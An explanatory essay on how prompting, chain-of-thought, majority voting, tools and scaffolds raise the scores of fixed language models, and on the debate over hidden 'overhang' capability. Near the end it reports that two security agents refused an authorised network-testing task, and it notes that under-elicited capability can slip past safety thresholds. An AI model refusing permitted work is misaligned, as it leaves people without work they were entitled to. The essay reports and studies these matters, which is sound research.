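# Sudden gains from prompting and scaffolding on fixed AI models

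## How one model can have many scores

A large language model is a program that continues text. A developer trains it at great expense, and its internal numbers then stay fixed unless someone trains it further. Its test scores can still change. A user can reword the question, have the model write out its working, connect it to a calculator, or run it forty times and keep the most common answer. Any of these can raise a score without changing the model, sometimes by tens of percentage points in an afternoon. Researchers have been finding such gains since the early 2020s, and they still disagree about what the gains mean for the pace of AI progress.

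### What happens when a model answers

A model's weights are the internal numbers that determine how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far. A large model has billions of weights. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. In Claude models, made by the AI company Anthropic, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Developers set the weights through training. In pretraining, the long first stage, they adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. A *fixed model* is one whose weights are identical in all the runs being compared.

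Almost everything else can vary from run to run. The prompt is the text given to the model, which includes the question and any instructions or solved examples. The context window is the amount of text the model can draw on at one time, including its own response, as Anthropic's *Context windows* explains. So a model that writes down an intermediate sum can use it in the next step.

The weights supply only probabilities, so some rule has to pick the actual token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random, and a setting known as temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. At a higher temperature the same question can produce a different answer each time. (Even at temperature zero, Anthropic warns, identical inputs may give different outputs.)

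A model only produces text. To call a tool, it writes a request that names the tool and its inputs in an agreed format. Ordinary software detects the request, runs the tool (such as a calculator or web search), and adds the result to the context window. In an agent loop, the software repeatedly shows the model the state of the task, carries out the action the model proposes, and adds the result to the context.

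The program that does all this is called the scaffold, or harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model and a harness together, and gives the harness six jobs: preparing what the model observes, choosing what enters the context window, running the loop, executing actions, storing results, and checking for errors. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, similarly defines the scaffold as all of the agent's fixed code, including the code that extracts the final answer from the model's response.

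### One question, four set-ups

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) worked mainly with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on text and code. One of their tests was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The paper includes a similar problem, in which a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and then gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. How many loaves does it have? The answer is 74.

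Suppose first that the model has to answer immediately. The prompt contains a few example questions, each followed only by a number, and the model responds with only a number. It can't write out intermediate steps such as 93 + 39 = 132. Codex solved 19.7% of GSM8K problems this way.

Newer models, at least small ones, also have trouble with this set-up. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested several small models by giving them bare multiplications to complete, with room for only ten tokens. Qwen3.5-2B got 66.6% right when neither number had more than two digits and 26.5% when both had three. Its wrong answers were close, missing by only 1.1% on average.

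In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved examples in the prompt show their working, and the model writes out its own working before it answers. This raised Codex's score to 65.6%. In the sample that Gao and colleagues print, however, the model still gets the bakery question wrong. It adds 93 and 39 correctly and then computes 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. The arithmetic is right, but the model subtracts the six returned loaves instead of adding them.

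Written working can also fail because the model must still compute every intermediate step correctly. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) makes this point about the whole family of techniques. Teaching the model a method in the prompt can help. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of how these systems work, includes a small demonstration in which a model got one of three multiplications right and gave 299 × 89 as 26,911 instead of 26,611. With a worked method for multiplying in the prompt, the same model got all three right. Three problems is a tiny sample, but it shows how a prompt can improve a model's arithmetic.

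The third set-up is a majority vote. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains of thought for each question and chose the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. They did no additional training. On GSM8K, Codex reached 78.0%, and PaLM-540B, a large Google model, rose from 56.5% with a single chain to 74.4% with voting.

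Why should asking the same model again help at all? Take a question with only two possible answers, and suppose each sample is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of five is right when three, four or five samples are right:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² ≈ 0.346
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 0.259
- all five right: 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078

The total is about 0.68, so voting raises accuracy from 60% to about 68%. With 41 samples, accuracy would be about 90%. But if each sample is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right about 32% of the time, and adding more samples lowers accuracy further.

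Most questions have more than two possible answers, which usually helps majority voting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right on only 30% of its samples. The right answer still wins the vote if the other 70% are split among ten wrong answers at 7% each, but it loses if they concentrate on one wrong answer. If a model usually subtracts the returned loaves, the vote will choose 62, and will do so more reliably with forty samples than with five.

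An average score is a poor guide to what voting will do. A model that scores 60% on a two-answer test might have a 60% chance of getting each question right, in which case enough votes would bring its score close to 100%. Or it might always get the same 60% of questions right and the rest wrong, in which case voting would add nothing. Real tests presumably fall in between.

In the last set-up, the model can use a Python interpreter for calculations. Gao and colleagues had Codex write a short Python program instead of a prose solution, and the interpreter ran the program and returned the answer. Codex scored 72.0% with one program per question and 80.4% with a vote over 40 programs.

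The advantage of writing programs grew when the arithmetic got harder. In a second version of the test, the researchers replaced one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. The score for answering at once fell to 5.0%, and the score for written reasoning fell to between 20% and 23% (the paper's text and table differ slightly). The score for programs stayed at about 61%. The researchers also compared 25 pairs of written solutions with and without the large numbers. In 16 pairs the reasoning was nearly identical, which suggests that the drop came more from arithmetic errors than from poor planning.

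The interpreter can't detect a bad plan. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it will faithfully execute a wrong program. A program that wrongly subtracts the six returned loaves will print 62 every time, even though its arithmetic is correct.

### What people can change without full retraining

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) sorted techniques like these into five kinds in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The fifth, better data for fine-tuning, appears below as light fine-tuning.

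| Kind of change | What it alters | Example | Are the model's weights untouched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text that goes in | Solved examples, or a request to reason step by step | Yes |
| Tools | What the model can call on | A Python interpreter or a web browser | Yes, if the prompt explains the tool; no, if fine-tuning teaches it |
| Scaffolding | The program around the model | An agent that gives sub-tasks to copies of the model | Yes |
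| Choice among solutions | How one answer emerges from many | A majority vote, or a second model that rates candidates | Yes for a vote; rating usually needs extra training |
| Light fine-tuning | The weights themselves | Training on cleaned data or on a larger model's explanations | No |

The published results for the tools row include both prompting and fine-tuning. Codex needed only a prompt to use Python. Toolformer, a model that can call tools such as a calculator and a search engine, was fine-tuned to do so, which Davidson and colleagues estimate took about 0.1% of its original training compute (the computation used to train it). Both count as *elicitation*, meaning any effort to get better performance from an existing model, but only the Codex result is a gain on a fixed model.

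"Light" also covers a wide range of training compute. Teaching one model to use a web browser took roughly 0.01% of the original compute, while fine-tuning another on a carefully cleaned set of scientific text took about 10%, which is too much to call light. Techniques that don't change the weights need no training compute, but many need more compute to run. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a chain of thought takes about ten times as much compute per answer, and that one elaborate coding agent took about eighty times as much. They also express each improvement as a *compute-equivalent gain*, the extra training compute that would have produced the same result.

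Models newer than those of 2022 also show this effect. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), other AI models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to use on tests of reasoning about what other people believe. The model scored 0.489 without a scaffold. The scaffolds raised its score by 0.275 on average, and the best one raised it to 0.912.

Scaffolds can also lower scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested a scaffold with several cooperating agents on questions about social bias. The scaffold cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage supplied the answer, but raised it slightly, from 96.8% to 98.6%, when the passage left the answer open.

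### What a scaling curve plots

The standard chart of AI progress is a scaling curve, in which each point is one model. The horizontal axis shows the amount of a resource used to train the model, most often compute, and usually on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase. The vertical axis shows the model's performance, measured by its error in predicting text or its score on a benchmark (a standard test). Early work on scaling laws found that prediction error falls smoothly and predictably as models, data and compute grow, and forecasters have relied on this pattern ever since.

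Benchmark scores track compute less closely. Guo and colleagues give the example of Llama 3.1, Meta's family of open models. The largest version took about 4.4 times as much computing time to train as the next largest and scored 1.7 points higher on GSM8K. Both scored near the top of that test, so the larger model had little room to improve on the smaller one.

The points on a curve are comparable only if every model was tested under the same *evaluation protocol*, which is the combination of prompt, tools, number of attempts and scoring rules. Codex's training compute is fixed, so its position on the horizontal axis is too, but its height could be 19.7, 65.6, 72.0 or 78.0 depending on the protocol.

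Rankings between models can flip in the same way. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, PaLM-540B with written reasoning scored 56.9%, 37 points above Codex answering directly and 15 points below Codex writing programs. Answer formatting can also affect scores. Bolton and colleagues had to make their scoring software accept answers with commas, since some models write 26,611 and others 26611.

A model's score may vary even between tests that use the same named protocol. When Codex reasons before answering GSM8K questions, Gao and colleagues report a score of 65.6% and Wang and colleagues report 60.1%. Both teams used greedy decoding and took their example questions from earlier work. The 5.5-point difference is fairly large for a score that forecasters would like to treat as a property of the model.

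When someone finds a better set-up, the old curve remains a correct record of the old protocol, and the new results need a separate, higher curve. The new curve may also have a different slope. Voting added 3.2 points on GSM8K for a model with 20 billion weights and 17.9 points for PaLM-540B, which has 540 billion, so the curve with voting is steeper as well as higher, which nobody could have predicted from the original scores.

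The jump from 19.7% to 65.6% looks enormous on such a chart, but we can't tell from its size in points how long ordinary progress would have taken to produce the same gain. We also can't tell from the scores alone how much of the further gain from Python is due to Codex and how much to the interpreter. This raises two questions. Do jumps that people find this way count as discontinuities, meaning single steps worth several years of progress at the earlier rate? And what can we learn from them about latent capability, the performance that a fixed model could reach under some set-up that nobody has yet tried?

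## How chain-of-thought prompting works and what it changed

Written reasoning raised Codex's score on GSM8K by far more than any of the other changes. Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google published the method in January 2022 in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, and it remains the standard example of a large gain on a fixed model. They got their main results by changing only the examples in the prompt, without any training or tools.

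### Eight worked examples

At the time, the solved examples in a prompt (a practice called few-shot prompting) usually gave only the answers. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the solution gives only the answer, 11. Wei and colleagues rewrote the solution to show that Roger started with 5 balls, that 2 cans of 3 make 6, and that 5 + 6 = 11. They illustrate the effect with a question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after the original example, but after the rewritten one it worked out that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer.

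The team wrote eight examples like this by hand, without tuning them, and used them for four of their five sets of maths problems. The fifth set was multiple-choice and had its own examples. They also tried the method on commonsense questions and on small symbol puzzles, such as joining the last letter of each word in a person's name. The models were PaLM, Codex, several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, and two other Google models, LaMDA and UL2.

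On GSM8K, PaLM-540B rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. That was just above the best earlier result, 55%, which came from a GPT-3 fine-tuned for the purpose and paired with a second model that checked its answers. When the researchers corrected PaLM's arithmetic with a calculator, its score rose a little further, to 58.6%. Smaller models did much worse:

| Model | Weights | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, with written reasoning |
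|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

(The GPT-3 sizes are Wei and colleagues' best guess.) Between the smallest and largest PaLM, the answer-only score rises by 13 points and the score with reasoning by almost 53. Wei and colleagues concluded that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Plotted alone, the answer-only scores would have formed a nearly flat line and might have suggested that scale did little for this kind of problem.

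"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" concluded that the method helps only in models with around 100 billion weights or more. But in its own results, the 62-billion-weight PaLM tripled its maths score, and even the 8-billion-weight PaLM rose from 55.1% to 75.2% on a test of whether sentences about sport are plausible. The threshold therefore seems to depend on the task and the model family, and the claim that small models gain nothing is fair only for maths.

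Chain-of-thought prompting could make small models worse because they wrote fluent reasoning that didn't make sense, and one wrong step can make the final answer wrong. If a problem takes five steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will get through all five about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), while one that manages 70% per step will get through only about 17% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, as this calculation assumes, but it shows how a moderate improvement in single steps can produce a large jump in correct final answers. In one of the paper's examples, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and got 24 pieces, while the 540-billion-parameter PaLM first converted the length to 48 inches and got the correct answer, 8.

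The gain also depended on how many steps a problem needed. LaMDA-137B's score rose from 73.2% to 76.2% on problems with a single operation, but from 7.6% to 44.9% on MultiArith, a set of problems that need several.

The wording of the examples mattered less than one might expect. Three team members each wrote their own set, and every set roughly doubled LaMDA's score on GSM8K or did better. But on a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it, LaMDA scored 99.6% with one person's examples and 71.4% with another's. And when the team tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, a third member's prompt got a perfect score after two others couldn't write one that worked. The task would have seemed beyond the model if only those two had tried.

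### One sentence instead of eight examples

Four months later, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed the examples. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then added a second prompt such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get a final answer. A 2022 version of GPT-3 had solved 17.7% of MultiArith problems without the sentence and solved 78.7% with it. Its GSM8K score roughly quadrupled, from 10.4% to 40.7%. PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 12.5% to 43.0%.

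Worked examples with reasoning still did better, at 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. Eight examples without reasoning scored only 33.8% and 15.6%, lower than the single general-purpose sentence.

Some of the gains in the same paper depend on the phrase used to extract the model's answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge, reasoning raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8% with one phrase, but lowered it from 54.3% to 52.3% with another. Nearly all of the apparent improvement came from a baseline prompt that failed to draw out a usable answer. The maths gains persisted with the second phrase, and accuracy on MultiArith still rose from 22.7% to 79.3%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, reasoning lowered the score with both phrases.

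### Why writing things down helps

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design in which text passes through a stack of layers. Each token enters at the bottom as a list of numbers. In every layer, the model updates the numbers at each position using information from earlier positions, which is called attention, and then does a small calculation on the result. At the top, it turns the numbers at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

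The model processes all positions in parallel, one layer at a time. A long question therefore gets more parallel computation than a short one, but not more layers. If one part of a calculation needs the result of another, it has to happen in a later layer, and after the last layer the model has to produce a token even if the calculation is unfinished.

Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit because each new token is fed back into the model as input. Once a model working on the bakery problem has written "132" for the loaves sold, the next pass starts with that number and can use all the model's layers for the next calculation.

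Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, studied a task that makes the difference plain. It consists of applying a series of rearrangements to five objects. Suppose five cups stand in a row, and each instruction lists which old place fills each new place. "2 3 1 5 4" then means that the cup in second place moves to first, the cup in third place moves to second, and so on. Four instructions in a row go like this:

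- start: A B C D E
- 2 3 1 5 4 gives B C A E D
- 2 1 4 3 5 gives C B E A D
- 5 1 2 3 4 gives D C B E A
- 3 2 1 4 5 gives B C D E A

Cup B is first at the end. Each line was easy to work out because it needed only the line above and one instruction. Answering without the intermediate lines is much harder. In the coin puzzle, it matters only whether the number of flips is odd or even, so the flips can be counted in any order or all at once. Counting doesn't help with the cups because the order of the instructions matters.

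A partial shortcut is to combine instructions 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement, combine 3 and 4 at the same time, and then combine the two results. That takes two rounds instead of four. A thousand instructions would take ten rounds, and a million would take twenty. A model with many layers could therefore, in principle, get through quite a long list without writing anything. But its number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list would need more rounds than the model has layers.

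Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on this task. Models that had to answer at once mostly scored around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five options. Models that wrote out each arrangement learned the task well, provided they had more than a small minimum number of layers. To test whether the written steps helped only by giving the models more information to learn from, the researchers trained another group to predict the same intermediate arrangements without being able to read them back in. These models still could not do the task well, so the benefit came from using earlier results as inputs, not just from richer training data.

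### What the theorems establish

Mathematicians can make the argument precise by asking which problems a transformer could solve with the best possible weights, as the length *n* of the input grows and the number of layers stays fixed. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give the answer for different amounts of writing:

- **No written steps.** The transformer can solve only problems in a class known as TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can handle, using simple logic gates and gates that take a majority vote of their inputs. The circuit may get wider as the input gets longer, but not deeper.
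- **About log *n* steps.** This adds little, if anything. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem where it would help.
- **About *n* steps.** The transformer can now imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in. The cup problem is of this kind, with 120 states, one for each order of five cups.
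- **A number of steps that grows as a power of *n*.** The transformer can solve exactly those problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that also grows as some power of *n*. Computer scientists call this class P, and it covers most of what they regard as practically computable.

Li and colleagues prove a related result with a simple construction. A transformer can compute the output of any circuit with *T* logic gates by writing about *T* tokens, one for the value of each gate. It computes each value from the earlier tokens that hold that gate's inputs, so each pass only has to compute one gate, however deep the circuit is.

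The claim that a transformer can't solve the cup problem for lists of every length without writing out steps rests on a widely believed but unproved conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than a slightly larger class. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an August 2026 survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, still lists it as open whether TC⁰ is smaller even than P. Li and colleagues have a version that needs no conjecture. It applies to models that store their internal numbers with a fixed number of digits, as real models do. Without written steps, such a model can't take majority votes over long inputs, and it provably can't tell whether a long string contains an odd or an even number of ones. With enough written steps, it can tell.

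Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results also assume a slightly idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard design. More importantly, all of these theorems concern what *some* setting of the weights could do. They don't prove that training on ordinary text will find that setting, and Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link to real trained models a central open challenge. The theorems therefore explain why writing out steps can help, but we can't use them to work out how much this contributed to PaLM's 39-point gain on grade-school problems, most of which take only a handful of steps.

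### Or does the prompt only cue the right kind of text?

A rival explanation is that the model already has the skill, and the prompt only indicates which kind of document to continue. Language models learn from many kinds of text, including textbooks and worked solutions, and a bare question followed by "A:" could come before a careful solution or a careless one-word reply.

The best evidence for this comes from the 16 phrases that Kojima and colleagues tried on MultiArith, none of which contained information about how to solve the problems. "Let's think step by step" scored 78.7%, "Let's think about this logically" 74.5%, and "Let's think" 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, about the same as no phrase. The model's layers and the limits on what one pass can do were the same every time. Li and colleagues also point to earlier experiments in which examples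 with incorrect reasoning still helped, which is hard to explain if the model learns the method from the examples.

Wei and colleagues ran some controls that bear on both accounts. With ordinary examples LaMDA-137B scored 6.5% on GSM8K, and with written reasoning 14.3%. Then they varied the prompt:

- When the examples put the reasoning *after* the answer, the score was 6.1%.
- When the examples had a row of dots in place of the reasoning, it was 6.4%.
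- When the examples gave only an equation before the answer, it was 5.4%.

The reasoning-after-answer result is the most informative. The prompt contains the same worked solutions and cues the same kind of text, but the model has to give its answer before it writes any reasoning. The score didn't go up, as it should have if the cue alone were enough.

The dots gave the model extra tokens but no improvement, which Li and colleagues argue is what the serial account predicts. A dot doesn't record an intermediate result, so the model has nothing to feed back into its first layer and is left with the same number of serial steps as before. According to Wei and colleagues, the equations failed because turning a GSM8K story into an equation is itself the hard part, and the model needs to work through it in words. Writing the equation did help on easier problem sets, where it was obvious from the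 question.

However, the serial account also has a gap. Small models also get extra steps when they write out their reasoning, but they mostly did worse on maths that way. Extra steps help only if the model has learned to take them correctly, and the theorems don't explain why a model that can do so would do it only when prompted.

The two accounts probably explain different things. The cue explains why the model starts writing a solution, and the serial steps explain why writing one leads to better answers. None of these experiments cleanly separated the two effects. The phrases Kojima and colleagues tested changed the kind of text the model wrote and, presumably, how much useful working it contained, so either change could account for the gap between 57.5% and 78.7%. A cleaner test would hold the number of useful steps fixed and vary only the style.

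The words in a chain of thought may not be essential. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes looped transformers, which send their internal numbers through the same layers again instead of writing a token. In theory, they can carry out any deterministic computation that chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. This fits well with the serial account, in which the text is mainly a place to store results.

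### Who found it first

Wei and colleagues named the method and measured it, but researchers had already trained models to write out their reasoning on algebra problems as early as 2017. After OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, anyone could get the behaviour from an existing model just by asking.

Some of the first people to notice the effect of chain-of-thought prompting were players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on GPT-3, who compared notes on the anonymous forum 4chan. The writer Gwern keeps an *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* that lists several of their threads from 2020, including one in which players found the trick by talking to a fictional wolf goddess and another in which a game character works through arithmetic. It also lists posts by a user called kleptid from 17 July 2020, about seven weeks after the GPT-3 paper, and another user's tip from that year about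 having GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses.

Academic versions followed in 2021. Reynolds and McDonell proposed the prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" but didn't measure its effect across tasks. When Kojima and colleagues later tested that sentence on MultiArith, it scored 72.2%, only 6.5 points below their own prompt. Also in 2021, Nye and colleagues introduced "scratchpads", in which a model predicts a computer program's output by first writing down the intermediate results line by line. They concentrated on programs and, according to *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), used both fine-tuning and prompting. Wei and colleagues followed in January 2022, and Kojima and colleagues in May. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought without any special prompt.

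The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has said that the idea appeared several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release, which fits the dates in Gwern's list. People disagree about whether the long gap before publication held the field back. Some think it did, because AI companies began training models on chains of thought only after the method became widely known. Others think that asking a model to show its working is an obvious thing to try on a maths problem, that people inside the labs had already discussed it, and that it became popular when models got good enough to benefit.

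The results by model size give the second view some support, since the method does little to improve weak models' maths. But a model that could benefit was already available in 2020. In the note *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Andy Matuschak treats the episode as a case where people learned a year and a half late that a public model was much more capable than they had thought, and he asks whether testing before release can ever be reliable. The 46.9% that GPT-3 scored in Wei and colleagues' tests came from a later, further-trained version, so it doesn't show what the 2020 model would have scored. Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3, though, and its largest version improved sharply when it wrote out its reasoning.

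## The view that large hidden capability is waiting to be found

Because users found a large ability in GPT-3 after its public release, some people expect that today's models may hold others. This is usually called an *overhang*, meaning latent capability large enough that its discovery would raise performance quickly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the word about GPT-4 a week after OpenAI released it. Willison (2023), in *4 items tagged “jackclark”*, quotes him as writing that neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue as to the true extent of GPT-4's capability surface", and that people would discover it together over the following years.

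### Why a failed test proves little

*GPT 3*, Gwern's account of early experiments with GPT-3, argues that "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". A prompt that reliably gets correct answers shows that the model can do the task, but if a prompt fails, another might still work. Gwern compares this to giving a child an IQ test. A child who is frightened, bored or unsure of the language can easily score badly, but it's hard to score well by accident.

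OpenAI's GPT-3 paper reported a score below chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and better prompts raised the score above 70%. For translation from French, OpenAI had put ten sample translations in the prompt. Reynolds and McDonell got better results with no samples, just the labels "French:" and "English:", apparently because the model had been continuing the ten samples as if they were a story.

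"Any prompt" has to exclude some prompts, because a prompt could contain the answer, or a complete program for the model to carry out line by line, and then nearly every task would count as something the model can do. The claim is interesting only for prompts that someone could write without knowing the solution. "Let's think step by step" easily meets that condition, but a prompt with a worked method for every type of problem may not.

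Evidence that a model lacks a capability can sometimes be stronger than a string of wrong answers. Gwern gave GPT-3 examples of a parity task, where the answer is 0 or 1, and looked at the probability the model assigned to each answer. The probabilities stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples the prompt contained, so the model showed no sign of even partly picking up the rule. Li and colleagues' parity proof is stronger evidence, but it applies only to models that answer without written steps, so it doesn't rule out the capability in other set-ups.

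Bowman (2023) writes in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that a company training a larger model is "buying a mystery box", because scaling laws predict the model's average error on text but not which skills it will have. Training doesn't reveal all of those skills either. Researchers apparently noticed even GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in a prompt only after OpenAI had trained it. Bowman concludes that no known test or analysis can rule out another surprise like written reasoning.

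Bowman is also wary of successes, since a model may have memorised a particular example, and the person giving a demonstration may have picked the best of many attempts. Some failures do seem to reveal real weaknesses. In 2023 models still struggled with negation after researchers had made honest efforts to help them. So repeated failure is some evidence of a weakness when capable people have tried hard. Bowman's argument shows that developers can't write a complete list of a model's abilities, but it doesn't show how much the list leaves out.

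### Why testers may find less than later users

A 2025 post by Gabriel Alfour, *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad*, makes the stronger claim that the undiscovered capability is large. Alfour has studied open models at the AI company Conjecture. His argument also starts from GPT-3, and he adds that people keep finding more capability in models as they get better at prompting, build better scaffolds and study the models' internals.

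The next premise is that competition pushes companies towards building the next model rather than studying the one they have. Alfour imagines a company that starts on a new generation only once it is confident it has got everything out of the old one. Such a company would leave much less capability undiscovered, but real companies don't work this way.

A test result therefore measures what the testers managed to get from a model, which may be well below what it can do. Alfour argues that treating the result as a ceiling requires believing that today's evaluators are better at elicitation than the engineers of the next two, five or ten years.

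Users can find abilities that evaluators missed because they try many more prompts. As a rough illustration, suppose one prompt in 10,000 brings out some ability. An evaluator who tries 300 prompts at random has about a 3% chance of finding one that works (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰). Users who together try 100,000 prompts are almost certain to find one. Skilled testers search much better than chance, so the real gap is smaller, but users can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

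Hidden capability is a problem for safety policies that depend on capability thresholds. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards once a model scores 50% on a test of some dangerous skill. The model scores 45%, so the developer releases it without them. A year later, someone finds a scaffold that raises its score to 70%. The model could already have passed the threshold at release with that scaffold, so the safeguards come a year late.

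Alfour says that evaluators give false reassurance if they elicit a model's capabilities weakly, but that publishing effective elicitation methods helps everyone else build more capable systems.

The argument's weakest point is its assumption that methods developed for newer models will work on older ones. Today's tests understate today's models only if that is true. Alfour expects many methods that work on weaker models to work on newer ones as well, but that is a different claim. The evidence that newer methods work on older models is mixed. Chain-of-thought prompting improved the largest 2020 version of GPT-3 but made small models worse at maths. A scaffold written for a 2026 model may rely on planning and error-checking that a 2023 model can't do.

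The argument also depends on people continuing to discover new methods. When a reader asked for an example of something useful that better elicitation could get from current models, Alfour replied that failing to think of one proves little, since people know much more about using models than they did three years ago and will presumably know more in another three. That extrapolation is reasonable, but the first few years included the easiest discoveries. Alfour accepts that people find the easiest methods first and that the overhang has shrunk in some respects, but still calls it "consistently under-estimated". Other replies to the post argued that training now elicits much of the capability that clever prompting once did.

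More recent support comes from computer security. *Import AI 438* (Clark, 2025) describes ARTEMIS, a scaffold in which a supervising agent directs any number of sub-agents and a separate module checks their findings. Its developers, at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Gray Swan AI, had it search for vulnerabilities in a university network of about 8,000 machines, alongside six existing agents and ten human professionals. ARTEMIS performed at the professionals' level. Three of the existing agents found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it got stuck on a rigid plan. Clark concludes that today's systems are "under-elicited and more powerful than they appear".

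The three scores of zero reveal little about ability. Any working scaffold looks like a breakthrough compared with an agent that refuses to start, so the apparent size of an overhang depends heavily on the baseline.

### Unhobbling

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, argues that training gives a model great raw ability, but fixable defects stop the model from using it. Aschenbrenner calls fixing these defects "unhobbling" and counts it as one of three sources of progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4, along with more compute and more efficient algorithms. His first example of a defect is the lack of written reasoning, which he compares to having to answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind.

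In mid-2024 Aschenbrenner thought models were still badly hobbled. They had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer and, like a clever new employee five minutes after arriving, knew nothing about the user's job. GPT-4 could also reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens, which Aschenbrenner equates to a few minutes of human thought, whereas millions of tokens would correspond to months.

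Aschenbrenner estimates the effect of longer thinking using a result from the board game Hex, where each 16-fold increase in compute during play could replace about a 10-fold increase in training compute. At that rate, 10,000 times more thinking would be equivalent to roughly 2,000 times more training compute, or very roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner makes this estimate conditional on a similar relationship holding for language models, and a board game is weak evidence that it does.

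Much of this goes beyond what a fixed model could do. Aschenbrenner thought models already had most of the raw ability for long projects but would need a new kind of training to learn to plan and correct their errors. The essay also counts reinforcement learning from human feedback as a past unhobbling, though it changes a model's weights by training it towards responses that people prefer. On a set of agent tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, GPT-4 scored 5% after pretraining alone, 20% in the form OpenAI released, and nearly 40% after further training, tools and better scaffolding. Prompts and scaffolds can account for at most part of the rise from 20% to nearly 40%.

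Unhobbling is also hard to measure. Aschenbrenner calls it "the hardest to quantify" of the three sources but still draws it on the same chart as the other two, in factors of ten, as a rough illustration. Critics asked what the factors of ten measured. Developers can count the operations used in training, but they can only estimate the compute-equivalent gain from an unhobbling, and the estimate depends on the test. Aschenbrenner estimates that written reasoning is worth more than a tenfold increase in compute on maths and reasoning problems, but Kojima and colleagues found that it lowered the score on CommonsenseQA.

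It isn't clear how to separate unhobbling from scale. In Wei and colleagues' results, the smallest PaLM scored 4.9% on GSM8K when it answered directly, and the largest scored 56.9% when it wrote out its reasoning, a difference of 52 points. If we increase the size first and then add reasoning, size accounts for 13 points and reasoning for 39. If we add reasoning first, it accounts for −0.8 points and size for 52.8. Both calculations are correct. The gain comes from combining size and reasoning, so a chart that stacks them as separate blocks has to divide it arbitrarily. The improvements are real, but an arbitrary split is a poor basis for projecting unhobbling as a separate trend.

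### Existence, size and speed

People who argue for an overhang often conflate three claims: that some latent capability exists, that there is a lot of it, and that it would arrive suddenly. The GPT-3 episode alone makes it very likely that any new model has some latent capability. Gwern's and Bowman's arguments also support this first claim, but they don't show how much capability is hidden. Alfour and Aschenbrenner both argue that the amount is large.

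Even if a model has a lot of hidden capability, people may uncover it gradually. The same 40-point gain could come from one new prompt in a week or from forty small improvements to the model's scaffold over three years.

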